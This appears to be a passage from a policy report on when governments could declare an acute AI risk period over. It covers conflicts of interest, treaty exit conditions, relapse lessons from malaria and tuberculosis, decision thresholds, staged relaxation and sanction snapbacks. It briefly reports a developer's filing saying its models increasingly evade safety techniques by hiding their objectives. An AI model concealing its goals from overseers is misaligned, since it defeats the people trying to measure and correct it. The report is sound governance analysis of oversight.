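How an inspectorate handled difficult episodes would be better evidence of whether it will last than years without a serious test. If it had found a violation by one of its most powerful members, published the finding and made the member comply, it would have shown that it could enforce its rules. It should also have kept its budget and access through changes of government in the leading AI countries. Governments could rehearse other shocks, such as the sudden loss of the largest funder, and measure how long the remaining members took to restore inspections. If a powerful member could block an unwelcome finding without consequences, the inspectorate's continued existence would be no reason to expect the risk to stay low.

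## Who gains from saying the danger has passed

A powerful state is most likely to block an unwelcome finding when it has a lot to gain from a reassuring one. Companies and politicians can be in the same position, and some people would gain from the opposite mistake of never declaring the danger over. A motive doesn't make someone wrong, but it is a reason to give less weight to their announcement and more to evidence that others can check.

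| Who | What they could gain from declaring the period over | What they could gain from prolonging the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Fewer delays, easier fundraising | A reputation for caution, and rules that smaller rivals cannot afford |
| Governments | Economic growth, a lead over other countries | Restraint by a rival, and emergency powers |
| Politicians | Relief from a costly policy | Votes from a worried public |
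| Safety bodies and campaigners | Credit for success | Budgets, staff and influence |

### What developers stand to gain

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. A company of that size can gain a great deal by releasing a risky model, while other people would bear most of any damage. Suppose a release would earn the company $50 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $20 trillion. The expected damage is $200 billion, four times the gain. But shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $15 billion, and they can expect to profit from the release.

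Insurance would not close this gap. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Lawsuits would not close it either, because an existential catastrophe might leave nobody to sue.

The law gives companies some reason to be frank, because any company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose the risks to investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. Nolan reports that they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also wrote that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that they have become better at getting around some safety techniques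 by hiding their objectives. It warned that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". A company that wanted to declare the acute period over would first have to explain why this warning no longer applied.

The length of the warnings means less. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the risk sections of several technology companies. Anthropic's has 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but the one from Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, had 50,400. Lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over an omitted one. The law also protects investors and not the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus.

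Still, if a company announced that the danger had passed but kept warning its shareholders about human extinction in these filings, the public would have reason to doubt the announcement.

### When alarm is good for business

Anthropic's founders presented the share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. The day before trading began, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while racing to build AI that improves itself. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, writes that the organizers also accuse Anthropic of dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

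Anthropic had already faced questions about its motives in September, when its chief executive and OpenAI's were warning that their own models were dangerous. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that analysts and former government evaluators thought the companies wanted public favour and a say in their own safety rules at a time when they needed new capital. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is better evidence of sincerity than calling for regulation because a pause costs money.

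Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks that talk of extinction also draws attention away from harm AI already does, for example in warfare. If she is right, a company can profit from alarm about the future as well as from reassurance. The critics have interests too, since those who signed the statement include the heads of other AI companies and campaigners whose organizations depend on public concern. Those interests are no reason to dismiss the charge about the pause, which anyone can check against Anthropic's published policy.

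President Trump has asked when the leaders of an industry ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. One possible answer is that the rules they want would hurt their competitors more. If testing a new model costs $100 million whoever builds it, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue spends 0.2% of it on the test, while one with $200 million spends half. Established developers might therefore welcome strict testing for selfish reasons, even if it is necessary, and might want it to continue after the danger has gone.

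Safety bodies have a similar conflict of interest, since declaring the danger over would threaten their funding. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Safety bodies have far less money at stake, though. Anthropic's share offering raised about 8,000 times the yearly budget of CAISI, the US testing centre. Even a small organization can distort a decision if governments rely on it to say when the danger has ended, so its forecasts need checking too.

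### Trump's statements between September and November

In his 2026 remarks, Trump denied that the acute period had begun, so he was not declaring it over. The remarks still show that a government's public position on AI risk can shift within two months.

| Date | What Trump said | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | He had no concerns about extinction, but worried about losing the AI race | Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were urging a slowdown |
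| 14 September | The idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" | Anthropic's chief executive had just called for slower development |
| 8 November | "I don't mind guardrails" | Republicans had just lost more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats |

In *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, Constantin (2026) reports that Trump said America led China by about a year. Four days later he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Even if he were right, that protection would end with his term. Stocks slipped the same morning on the prospect of a slower AI build-out. AI has been a major driver of recent American growth, so any president would have an immediate economic reason to play down the danger.

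By November Trump was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards that did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that it was unclear how strong those safeguards would be. The election results reported by CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026) may have influenced him, but the incidents that came to light during the autumn may have too. His worry about China did not change. A leader who thinks mainly about the AI race has a reason to call AI safe at home and would be glad to see a rival slow down.

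Governments can also lose interest in a danger without anyone announcing that it has passed. International AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of February 2025. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) welcomed the change, arguing that superintelligence seemed remote and that there was "not a shred of evidence" AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as a human technician. Fifteen months later, Anthropic told investors that its models were doing more and more of its research.

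The Brookings Institution, a think tank, disclosed that Meta is one of its donors, and the commentary states that no donation influenced it. The commentary's mistake is no reason to doubt that statement. Superforecasters with no obvious stake also underestimated AI progress, so removing conflicts of interest would not have prevented this kind of error.

### What political money bought

Campaign groups funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That would pay for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for almost eight years. Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose biggest donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules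 that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The two networks' biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest general election races also lost. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, and the observers he interviewed think the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

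So the industry's spending did not win over American voters in 2026. Given current public opinion, a politician there might even gain more votes by continuing to warn about AI than by saying the danger has passed. Money may have more influence over a technical decision that few voters follow, such as how a treaty defines a safe model.

### Meeting the wording of a condition

Finke expects organizations with an economic stake in AI to put substantial effort into satisfying a relaxation condition "irrespective of the intent behind it". Others may spend money to keep an agreement in force after AI has become safe.

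The jailbreak test described earlier shows how a company could meet a condition without cheating. Suppose a treaty allows larger training runs once a model has survived 3,000 hours of attack without anyone finding an input that defeats all its safeguards. A company's model has such a weakness, and testers need 5,000 hours on average to find it. The chance that the model passes is

e^(−3,000/5,000) ≈ 55%.

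If the company submits four slightly different versions with the same weakness to separate test teams, the chance that at least one passes is about 96%. The company announces that result and releases the model. Once the public uses it for a million hours a day, people will find the weakness about 200 times a day, even if they find it no more often per hour of use than the testers would.

Someone who wanted the restrictions to last could abuse the same test by demanding three million hours. A much safer model, with a weakness that takes a million hours to find on average, would then fail 95% of the time. The rules would therefore have to set the number of hours in advance, base it on how much people will use the model, and count every version a company submits.

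States may also be able to exploit an agreement's default outcome. Finke proposes a five-year time limit, with conditions that a new organization would propose and the member states would have to approve. Needing their approval should keep the organization from setting the conditions too loosely or too strictly. If the states could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. But a state that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. MIRI's draft has the opposite weakness because it favours a state that wants delay. The default should therefore favour whichever mistake would do less harm.

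### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-tested remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own assessors. In 2013 the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. The result is relevant to AI because OpenAI's representatives have called for independent auditors if the government will not regulate. However, alignment is far harder to measure than smoke from a chimney.

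Within government, too, an agency responsible for winning the AI race should not decide whether AI is safe. The US Congress separated similar roles in 1974 when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. CAISI's informal reporting to the White House makes that separation harder to maintain for AI.

Adversarial review means rewarding capable people for proving the declaration wrong. The jailbreak exercise is direct evidence that this can work, because the public succeeded after the first testers had failed. Whether it would work for a broad judgement about the world is less clear, because nobody can test a claim about the next fifty years in the same way.

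Publishing dissent would let decision-makers see objections that managers might otherwise hide. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never learned of the objection. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died. This case doesn't show how often publishing dissent would change a decision.

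Whistleblower protection matters because staff may know about a problem before outsiders do. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. This is better evidence that rewards encourage reporting than that legal protection alone does. The study also covers only fraud, whereas an AI researcher may want to report a danger when nobody has broken the law. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to separate a warning from a breach of confidentiality.

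Finally, governments could require several bodies to declare the period over. Suppose each of three bodies has a 10% chance of declaring it over while the danger is still high, and an 80% chance once the danger has fallen. If they judge independently, the chances of a premature declaration and of a missed one both depend heavily on the voting rule.

| Who must agree | Chance of a declaration while the danger is high | Chance of a declaration once it has fallen |
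|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 10% | 80% |
| Two of the three | 2.8% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree is better on both counts than relying on one, while requiring all three would delay many correct declarations. But the benefit disappears if the bodies share a source of error. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors could consult several credit rating agencies, but the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could shop around for a favourable one. The official US inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. Three AI assessors who all relied on test results supplied by the developers could all make the same mistake.

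Including a body that has something to lose by agreeing would therefore help. If MIRI, which has warned about superintelligence for years, examined the evidence and concluded that the acute period was over, its conclusion would be more persuasive than another announcement by a company waiting to train its next model.

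## What a premature declaration would set off, and how to weigh it against an overdue one

Several independent bodies could agree that the acute risk period is over and still be wrong. Little would change on the first day, but over the following months legislators, officials and companies would make decisions that seem sensible if the danger has passed. Together, these decisions could remove whatever had been limiting the danger.

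### From a budget cut to a hidden relapse

Funding would probably be cut first, because a legislature that thinks the danger is over has little reason to pay for testing laboratories and chip inspectors. Skilled staff would leave for AI companies that pay more, and those who stayed would test fewer models and visit fewer data centres. Developers would see that inspections were rarer and that rivals had shortened their own checks, so they would release stronger models with fewer precautions and begin the large training runs that the restrictions had prevented. Incidents might become more common, but the number of reports could stay flat or fall because fewer people would be looking for them. Officials might take this as confirmation that the declaration was right.

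The table gives rough judgements of how far people could undo each step.

| What happens | What could undo it | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators cut safety budgets | Another vote | Months to a year |
| Experts leave | Hiring and training | Several years |
| Inspections lapse | New inspections, though the gap in the records remains | Months, if inspectors can still find the chips |
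| Developers drop precautions | An emergency order | Days or weeks, if they obey |
| Chips spread to unknown owners | A worldwide search | Years, and perhaps never completely |
| Researchers publish more efficient training methods | Nothing | Never |
| Somebody builds a dangerous model and copies spread | Nothing that others could verify | Never |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, stresses steps that cannot be reversed. Once enough chips have spread, nobody can rule out large untracked stocks, and nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The paper adds that nobody knows how much spread is too much, so a government could pass the point of no return without noticing.

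Even the reversible steps could take too long to reverse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the 18-month scenario described earlier, in which AI comes to outperform top experts. Progress speeds up, so the second half of the capability gain takes only about three months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months. A government that noticed its mistake halfway through the capability gain would have about three months to rebuild its inspectorate.

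### What the overhang would add

Ending a halt would also let developers use the overhang, the chips and methods that had been off limits to them. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so developers would have 16 times as much after a two-year halt. If better algorithms also kept cutting compute needs threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the combined gain would be 144-fold after two years and about 250,000-fold after five. Limiting training runs alone might not prevent this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute past algorithmic improvements had needed and concluded that compute caps are unlikely to slow algorithmic research dramatically.

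These multiples are probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train new models on them. The effect also depends on whether developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause or only resume their old rate of progress, a distinction made in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. It depends, too, on whether the limits end suddenly or gradually. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from the same group, looked for historical cases and found none. That is some reason to doubt that a pause in AI would produce an overhang, though few technologies have gone through a comparable halt.

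An overhang could reduce the danger in some cases. In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan considers a company that pauses for a year at the start of the 18 months and learns nothing about safety. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 70%, because the company resumes with more compute and spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company spends that year running a more dangerous model.

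This result depends on the assumption that a step to a stronger model is no more dangerous when developers take it quickly. If haste makes each step riskier, catching up could do more harm than the pause prevented. Haste seems likely to add risk after a premature declaration, because developers would be moving fastest when there were fewest people to test their models.

A growing stock of chips also leaves less time to respond to cheating. Gan models two countries that both pause, one of them six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, since most of its earlier progress came from ideas that spread from the leader. Two years later, if both sides had kept the agreement until then, it would need only 5.7 months. Governments that needed nine months to rebuild an inspectorate could finish before the follower caught up if it began cheating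 at the start of the pause, but not if it began two years later.

Governments could release an overhang in stages, but they might not have the patience. *Pause For Thought* quotes Nora Belrose, who expects countries outside a pause to start catching up, which would create political pressure to lift the pause as quickly as possible.

### Relapse in malaria and tuberculosis

Nobody has yet relaxed a worldwide halt on AI, but public health researchers have studied what happened when disease control weakened. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) identified 75 resurgences of malaria in 61 countries where the disease had been suppressed. Published reports attributed 68 of these (91%) at least in part to a weakened control programme. Reports also cited conditions that favoured transmission, such as migration, in 44 cases, and resistance to drugs or insecticides in 24. Programmes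 most often weakened for lack of money, in 39 cases according to the paper's abstract and 37 according to its main text.

The evidence behind these explanations is thin. Only 45 of the 273 causes suggested in the reports were backed by in-depth analysis, although 27 of those 45 also involved weakened programmes. More importantly, Cohen and colleagues collected only cases in which malaria returned, not programmes that weakened without a relapse, so the 91% is not the chance that malaria returns when a programme weakens. They note that malaria later resurged in only four of 50 programmes that had eliminated it completely.

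Sri Lanka nearly eliminated malaria, cutting yearly cases from 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, then stopped spraying houses with insecticide. Surveillance had also weakened, and more people were moving around for mining and farm work. In 1969 the country had 538,000 cases. Mauritius is a closer parallel to a premature declaration. After it was officially certified malaria-free, it stopped regular testing and scaled back mosquito control, and the disease returned following a natural disaster.

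Cohen and colleagues explain such relapses as a return to equilibrium. Local mosquitoes, climate and living conditions determine how much malaria a place will have if nobody intervenes. Spraying pushes the disease below that level but usually doesn't change the level. Similarly, inspections and limits on AI training hold the danger down, whereas an alignment method that every developer used would reduce the danger that returns when restrictions end.

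Recovery can take a long time, as it did with tuberculosis in New York City. The city's programmes lost government funding in the 1970s and 1980s, and the rate of disease tripled in 15 years, according to *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London* (Hayward and Coker, 2000). Routine surveillance did not cover drug resistance, HIV infection or whether patients finished their treatment, so people were slow to recognise the problem. People saw the need for action in 1987, but the city did not carry out a clear plan until 1992. By 1995 the epidemic had cost more than $1 billion.

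The funding cuts were only one cause. HIV had damaged many patients' immune systems, and tuberculosis spread in hospitals and homeless shelters. *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program* cites these factors, along with reduced funding and immigration, to explain the 14% national rise between 1989 and 1992.

New money helped to reverse the epidemic. *Drug resistance reversal* reports that the city expanded a programme in which health workers watch patients take their medicine, from fewer than 50 people in 1983 to more than 1,200 in 1994. Hayward and Coker put the fall in cases between 1992 and 1998 at 59%, but the totals they give, more than 3,700 and fewer than 1,000, would mean a fall of at least 73%. The 59% is probably right, because it implies about 1,560 cases in 1998, and *Control of tuberculosis in large cities in developed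 countries* reports that there were still 895 ten years later.

Some evidence also suggests that strained services miss more cases. Reeves, Basu and colleagues (2015), in *Tuberculosis control and economic recession*, studied 21 European Union countries. Health services detected a steady 85% or so of infectious cases until 2007, but the detection rate fell by an average of about 5% during the 2008 to 2011 recession. After a drop of that size, real cases could rise by 5% without reported cases increasing.

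### Where the comparison with AI fails

Malaria returned to roughly the level that local conditions would support, but an overhang could take AI capabilities well beyond where they stood before a halt. Health officials also knew how to control malaria and could start again after a relapse. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* reports that malaria surged in Uganda when a successful programme ended, and that renewed spraying worked. Nobody could start again after human extinction, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls for risk assessments that look ahead because evaluating a failure afterwards is useless if the failure is irreversible.

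The comparison may be too gloomy in other respects. Unlike mosquitoes, AI developers have an interest in preventing the harm, since they would suffer in a catastrophe like everybody else, and they might keep some precautions voluntarily. A lasting solution to alignment could also reduce the underlying danger, much as economic development and better health care can for malaria. The disease record is good evidence that people tend to let successful protection lapse, but we cannot derive a probability for AI from it.

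### The preparedness paradox

People let protection lapse partly because it has worked. The preparedness paradox is that when people prevent a disaster, others see little harm and conclude that the danger was never serious. Cohen and colleagues describe a version in malaria control, where the disease becomes less visible as a programme succeeds, and donors become more likely to withdraw. Foreign donors phased out their support for Thailand's programme in 1970, when under 2% of blood tests were finding malaria, and six years later 8% were.

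People may withdraw safeguards too early again, even after a relapse. The US government ended federal tuberculosis funding in 1972 as cases declined, and restored it after the disease came back. *Treatment of Active Tuberculosis in Chicago, 2008-2011* reports that once cases had reached a new low, the funding was at risk again and Chicago considered closing its clinics.

The mistake is easy to make because we would expect years without a catastrophe under either explanation. Suppose people think it equally likely that AI was never very dangerous and that it is dangerous but safety measures keep the risk close to zero. Ten years without a catastrophe are almost certain either way, so the odds should stay at 50:50.

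To tell the explanations apart, people have to see what happens without the measures. A malaria trial in Garki, Nigeria, cut the share of people infected from about 50% to under 5%, and infections rapidly climbed back to the old level when the trial ended. AI researchers could similarly remove one safeguard at a time in a securely isolated system and see whether the misbehaviour returned. That would test particular safeguards, but not a worldwide halt.

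The paradox is not inevitable. Many countries still vaccinate nearly all their children against diseases that parents no longer see. Cohen and colleagues credit this to a broad understanding of why vaccination has to continue. They want malaria control to become similarly routine, with long-term budgets that do not depend on the current number of cases.

### A break-even rule

Waiting can also be a mistake, so a government needs to know how sure it should be before declaring the period over. Let p be the probability that the danger remains, given all the evidence. Let E be the loss from declaring too early and L the loss from declaring too late. If the government declares now, its expected loss is p × E. If it waits, it loses something only if the danger has already gone, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. Declaring is better when

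p × E < (1 − p) × L,

which is the same as

p < L / (L + E).

If a premature declaration is 99 times as bad as an overdue one, the government should declare the period over only if the probability that the danger remains is below 1%. The limit is 10% if a premature declaration is nine times as bad, and 0.1% if it is 999 times as bad.

People may notice and correct a premature declaration in time to prevent a catastrophe, so E is the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it happens before the correction. Halving that chance, for example by keeping inspectors ready to return, roughly doubles the limit when the limit is small.

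The next table compares declaring now with waiting one more year, assuming that this chance is 20% and that a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. Its upper estimate of deaths from a year's delay, 62 million, comes from Bostrom's figures.

| What counts as a loss | E divided by L | Declare only if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with 62 million dying because of a year's delay | 26 | 3.6% |
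| People now alive, with 6.2 million dying because of a year's delay | 265 | 0.4% |
| As in the first row, plus 1,000 future people for each person now alive | 26,000 | 0.004% |
| The same, but the extra year also carries a 0.1% risk of extinction from other causes | 199 | 0.5% |

As with the waiting times compared earlier, counting future people favours caution only if waiting is safe for them. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting also puts them at risk, so the limit stays close to 0.5% however many of them there might be. At 1% a year, it would be nearly 5%.

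All of these limits allow a worrying amount of risk. A government that declared the period over at the 3.6% limit would accept about a 0.7% chance of human extinction. For comparison, the AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Whether waiting brings information

The rule so far assumes that waiting avoids the whole loss from a premature declaration. In practice, another year might bring little new evidence, and the government would then face the same choice again. Let d be the chance that, if the danger remains, another year's work would find it or remove it. Waiting a year avoids only that part of the loss, so the limit becomes

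L / (L + d × E).

| Chance that another year finds or removes the danger | Declare now if p is below (E is 99 times L) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0% | Waiting a year and then declaring is always worse |

Good research and monitoring therefore strengthen the case for waiting, and they also bring the wait to an end. Suppose p starts at 20% and each year's work has a 50% chance of exposing any danger that remains. After four years in which researchers find nothing, p is down to 1.5%, which is below the 2% limit, and the government can declare the period over. (False alarms would make waiting somewhat less attractive than these figures suggest.)

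### Whether the rule justifies waiting for ever

The most serious objection to the rule is that a large enough loss can justify any delay. If extinction is bad enough, the limit falls below any probability that real evidence could support. In the earlier example of a search for covert projects, a possible blind spot kept the probability of a hidden project at 1.2%, no matter how many years the monitors found nothing. A government with a limit of 1% would therefore never make the declaration.

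If the overhang keeps growing, a mistake does more harm with every year of waiting. If E starts at 99 times L and grows by 20% a year, the limit drops from 1% to 0.16% in ten years. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate that *Pause For Thought* covers, expects an indefinite pause either to collapse and release its overhang disastrously or to require increasingly harsh international pressure.

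But waiting another year is justified only if it brings some benefit. Once repeating the same search achieves almost nothing, the government should find better methods or, if it can't, choose between ending the restrictions and keeping them permanently. L is then the loss from never lifting them. If that loss is 30 times the loss from a single year's delay, the limit rises from 1% to 30 / (30 + 99), or 23%, so a probability of 1.2% is low enough for a declaration.

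People who give great weight to future generations may consider 30 years' worth of losses tiny compared with extinction, but a permanent ban might also deprive those generations of a great deal. If it destroyed a tenth of the future's value, and a premature declaration had a 20% chance of destroying all of it, the limit would be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33%. Someone who thinks humanity could flourish without superintelligence would put the loss from a ban much lower, and might reasonably prefer to keep it. A government that agrees should argue openly for a permanent ban, because renewing a temporary one every year would hide that choice from the people living under it.

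## How to wind down emergency measures in stages and keep the way back open

A government that decides against a permanent ban can lift its restrictions in stages. It can loosen one measure a little, watch what happens, and then go further or reverse the change. Some mistakes will then show up while people can still correct them.

### Raising a limit by steps

If the members of an agreement raise a compute limit gradually, as Finke imagines, they could apply each increase only to developers who work at inspected sites, then hold the limit at that level for a fixed time. Outside teams would test the new models, and inspectors would look for undeclared chips. The members would raise the limit again if the results met standards they had written beforehand, extend the hold if the results were unclear, and lower the limit if a serious fault appeared.

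The hold has to last longer than problems usually take to surface. OpenAI did not learn of some of its June 2026 incidents until August or September, so a one-month hold would have missed them.

Better training methods can also make each step larger than it looks. Suppose the members want to raise MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷ in six equal steps of 18 months. Each step multiplies the permitted compute by about 3.2. But if methods keep improving threefold a year, developers gain another factor of 5.2 during each step, so effective compute grows about 16-fold. To account for this, the members would have to keep restricting research while they raised the limit, or define the steps by what the models can do.

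Reversing a step is harder than lowering a limit, because the models developed during that step still exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, considers whether countries might have to delete such models and revert to weaker ones, which would be hard to verify. If the models could automate AI research, a country that secretly kept a copy might need little compute to race ahead. The members could reduce this danger by keeping new models at a few inspected sites until the hold ended.

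### Finke's timetable and MIRI's stages

Under Finke's five-year agreement, a new organization would propose the conditions for loosening the restrictions. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Since a single member could block approval, Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the conditions instead.

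The model for this is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they were sure which measures they needed. Finke would impose the restrictions on AI immediately, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, and postpone only the exit conditions. Members of the AI agreement could then see how safety research fared under the restrictions before deciding what it had to achieve.

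A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke based this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre opened. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one study. The short notice would also give the remaining members little time to prepare if the departing member itself wanted to race. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

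MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, to disable its large chip clusters or hand them over, under supervision. This would protect the other states better, but a state leaving in order to race would have little reason to cooperate.

The MIRI draft also describes a hypothetical staged path to an agreement. The United States and China first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. Next they open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs. They then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used. Only after that does the full agreement take effect. In the last two stages, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and then builds it while keeping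 the safety and coordination mechanisms.

Reversing these stages gives a sensible order for the way out, though Scher and colleagues do not propose it. The limits on training would loosen first, the exchange of information would continue for longer, and chip tracking would end last. Nobody can enforce a limit without knowing where the chips are, so tracking has to begin before the limit and outlast it. By the time of the exit, however, there may be more chips and better training methods, so the same amount of tracking would give less protection than it did on the way in.

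### Sunset clauses and triggers

Finke's five-year limit is a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless somebody renews it. MIRI's draft is open-ended, with a review conference every three years. A sunset clause guards against restrictions that outlive their purpose, but it can let restrictions that are still needed lapse because governments can't agree to renew them, which an open-ended rule avoids.

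A third option is to apply the sunset clause to the relaxation. MIRI's draft requires the United States and China to agree on any lasting change to the compute limit, so if China regretted an increase, the United States could block a return to the old limit. If each increase instead lapsed after two years unless both countries renewed it, the old limit would return without a vote.

The members may also need to tighten the rules before a sunset date, so they should agree in advance on which events would trigger this. These could be the discovery of a dangerous ability in a tested model, a large number of missing chips, or inspectors being refused entry to a site. MIRI's draft would let its technical body pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring showed worrying capabilities.

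Restoring a limit should require less evidence than loosening it, because restoring it by mistake usually does less harm. Suppose three teams test each new model. Each team has a 70% chance of flagging a dangerous model and a 10% chance of flagging a safe one, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for tightening | Dangerous models missed | Safe models that cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One team's warning is enough | 2.7% | 27% |
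| All three teams must agree | 66% | 0.1% |

Letting one team trigger a return to emergency measures catches far more of the dangerous models, but even if every model were safe, there would be an 85% chance of at least one false alarm over six steps. A return based on a single warning should therefore be brief unless further tests confirm the problem.

Triggers can also go out of date, because a growing stock of chips lets a cheating country catch up faster. At the start of the pause that Gan models, detecting cheating after ten months would be soon enough. A year later, catching up takes only 8.6 months, so detection after ten months would come after the leader had lost its lead.

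### What happened when Iran's sanctions snapped back

A snapback is a rule that automatically restores lifted restrictions when a stated trigger occurs. The best-known example comes from the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. Under the procedure described in Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a participant that believed Iran was seriously breaking the deal could first take the complaint to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it. If that failed, the participant could notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

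Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, explain that one permanent member of the UN Security Council could normally veto a proposal to restore sanctions. Under the Iran nuclear deal's snapback, the Council instead voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so one permanent member's veto was enough to bring the sanctions back.

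The United States tried to use the mechanism in August 2020, but the other participants replied that it no longer had the right because it had left the deal two years earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), the UN Secretary-General declined to proceed because of the uncertainty.

France, Germany and Britain succeeded in restoring UN sanctions on Iran in 2025. On 28 August they notified the Security Council, citing a stock of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. A joint statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office urged all states to respect them. Iran, Russia and China argued that the snapback was invalid because the three countries had broken their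 own commitments and skipped part of the dispute procedure.

The legal restrictions came back within a month, but the monitoring did not. The snapback authorized a panel of experts to watch for violations, but the Council had to appoint the panel's members by consensus and never did (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Nuclear inspectors had also been unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 (Associated Press, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The snapback may have made the inspectors' return harder, since Iran moved to suspend an agreement on cooperating with them after the sanctions returned (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend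 IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

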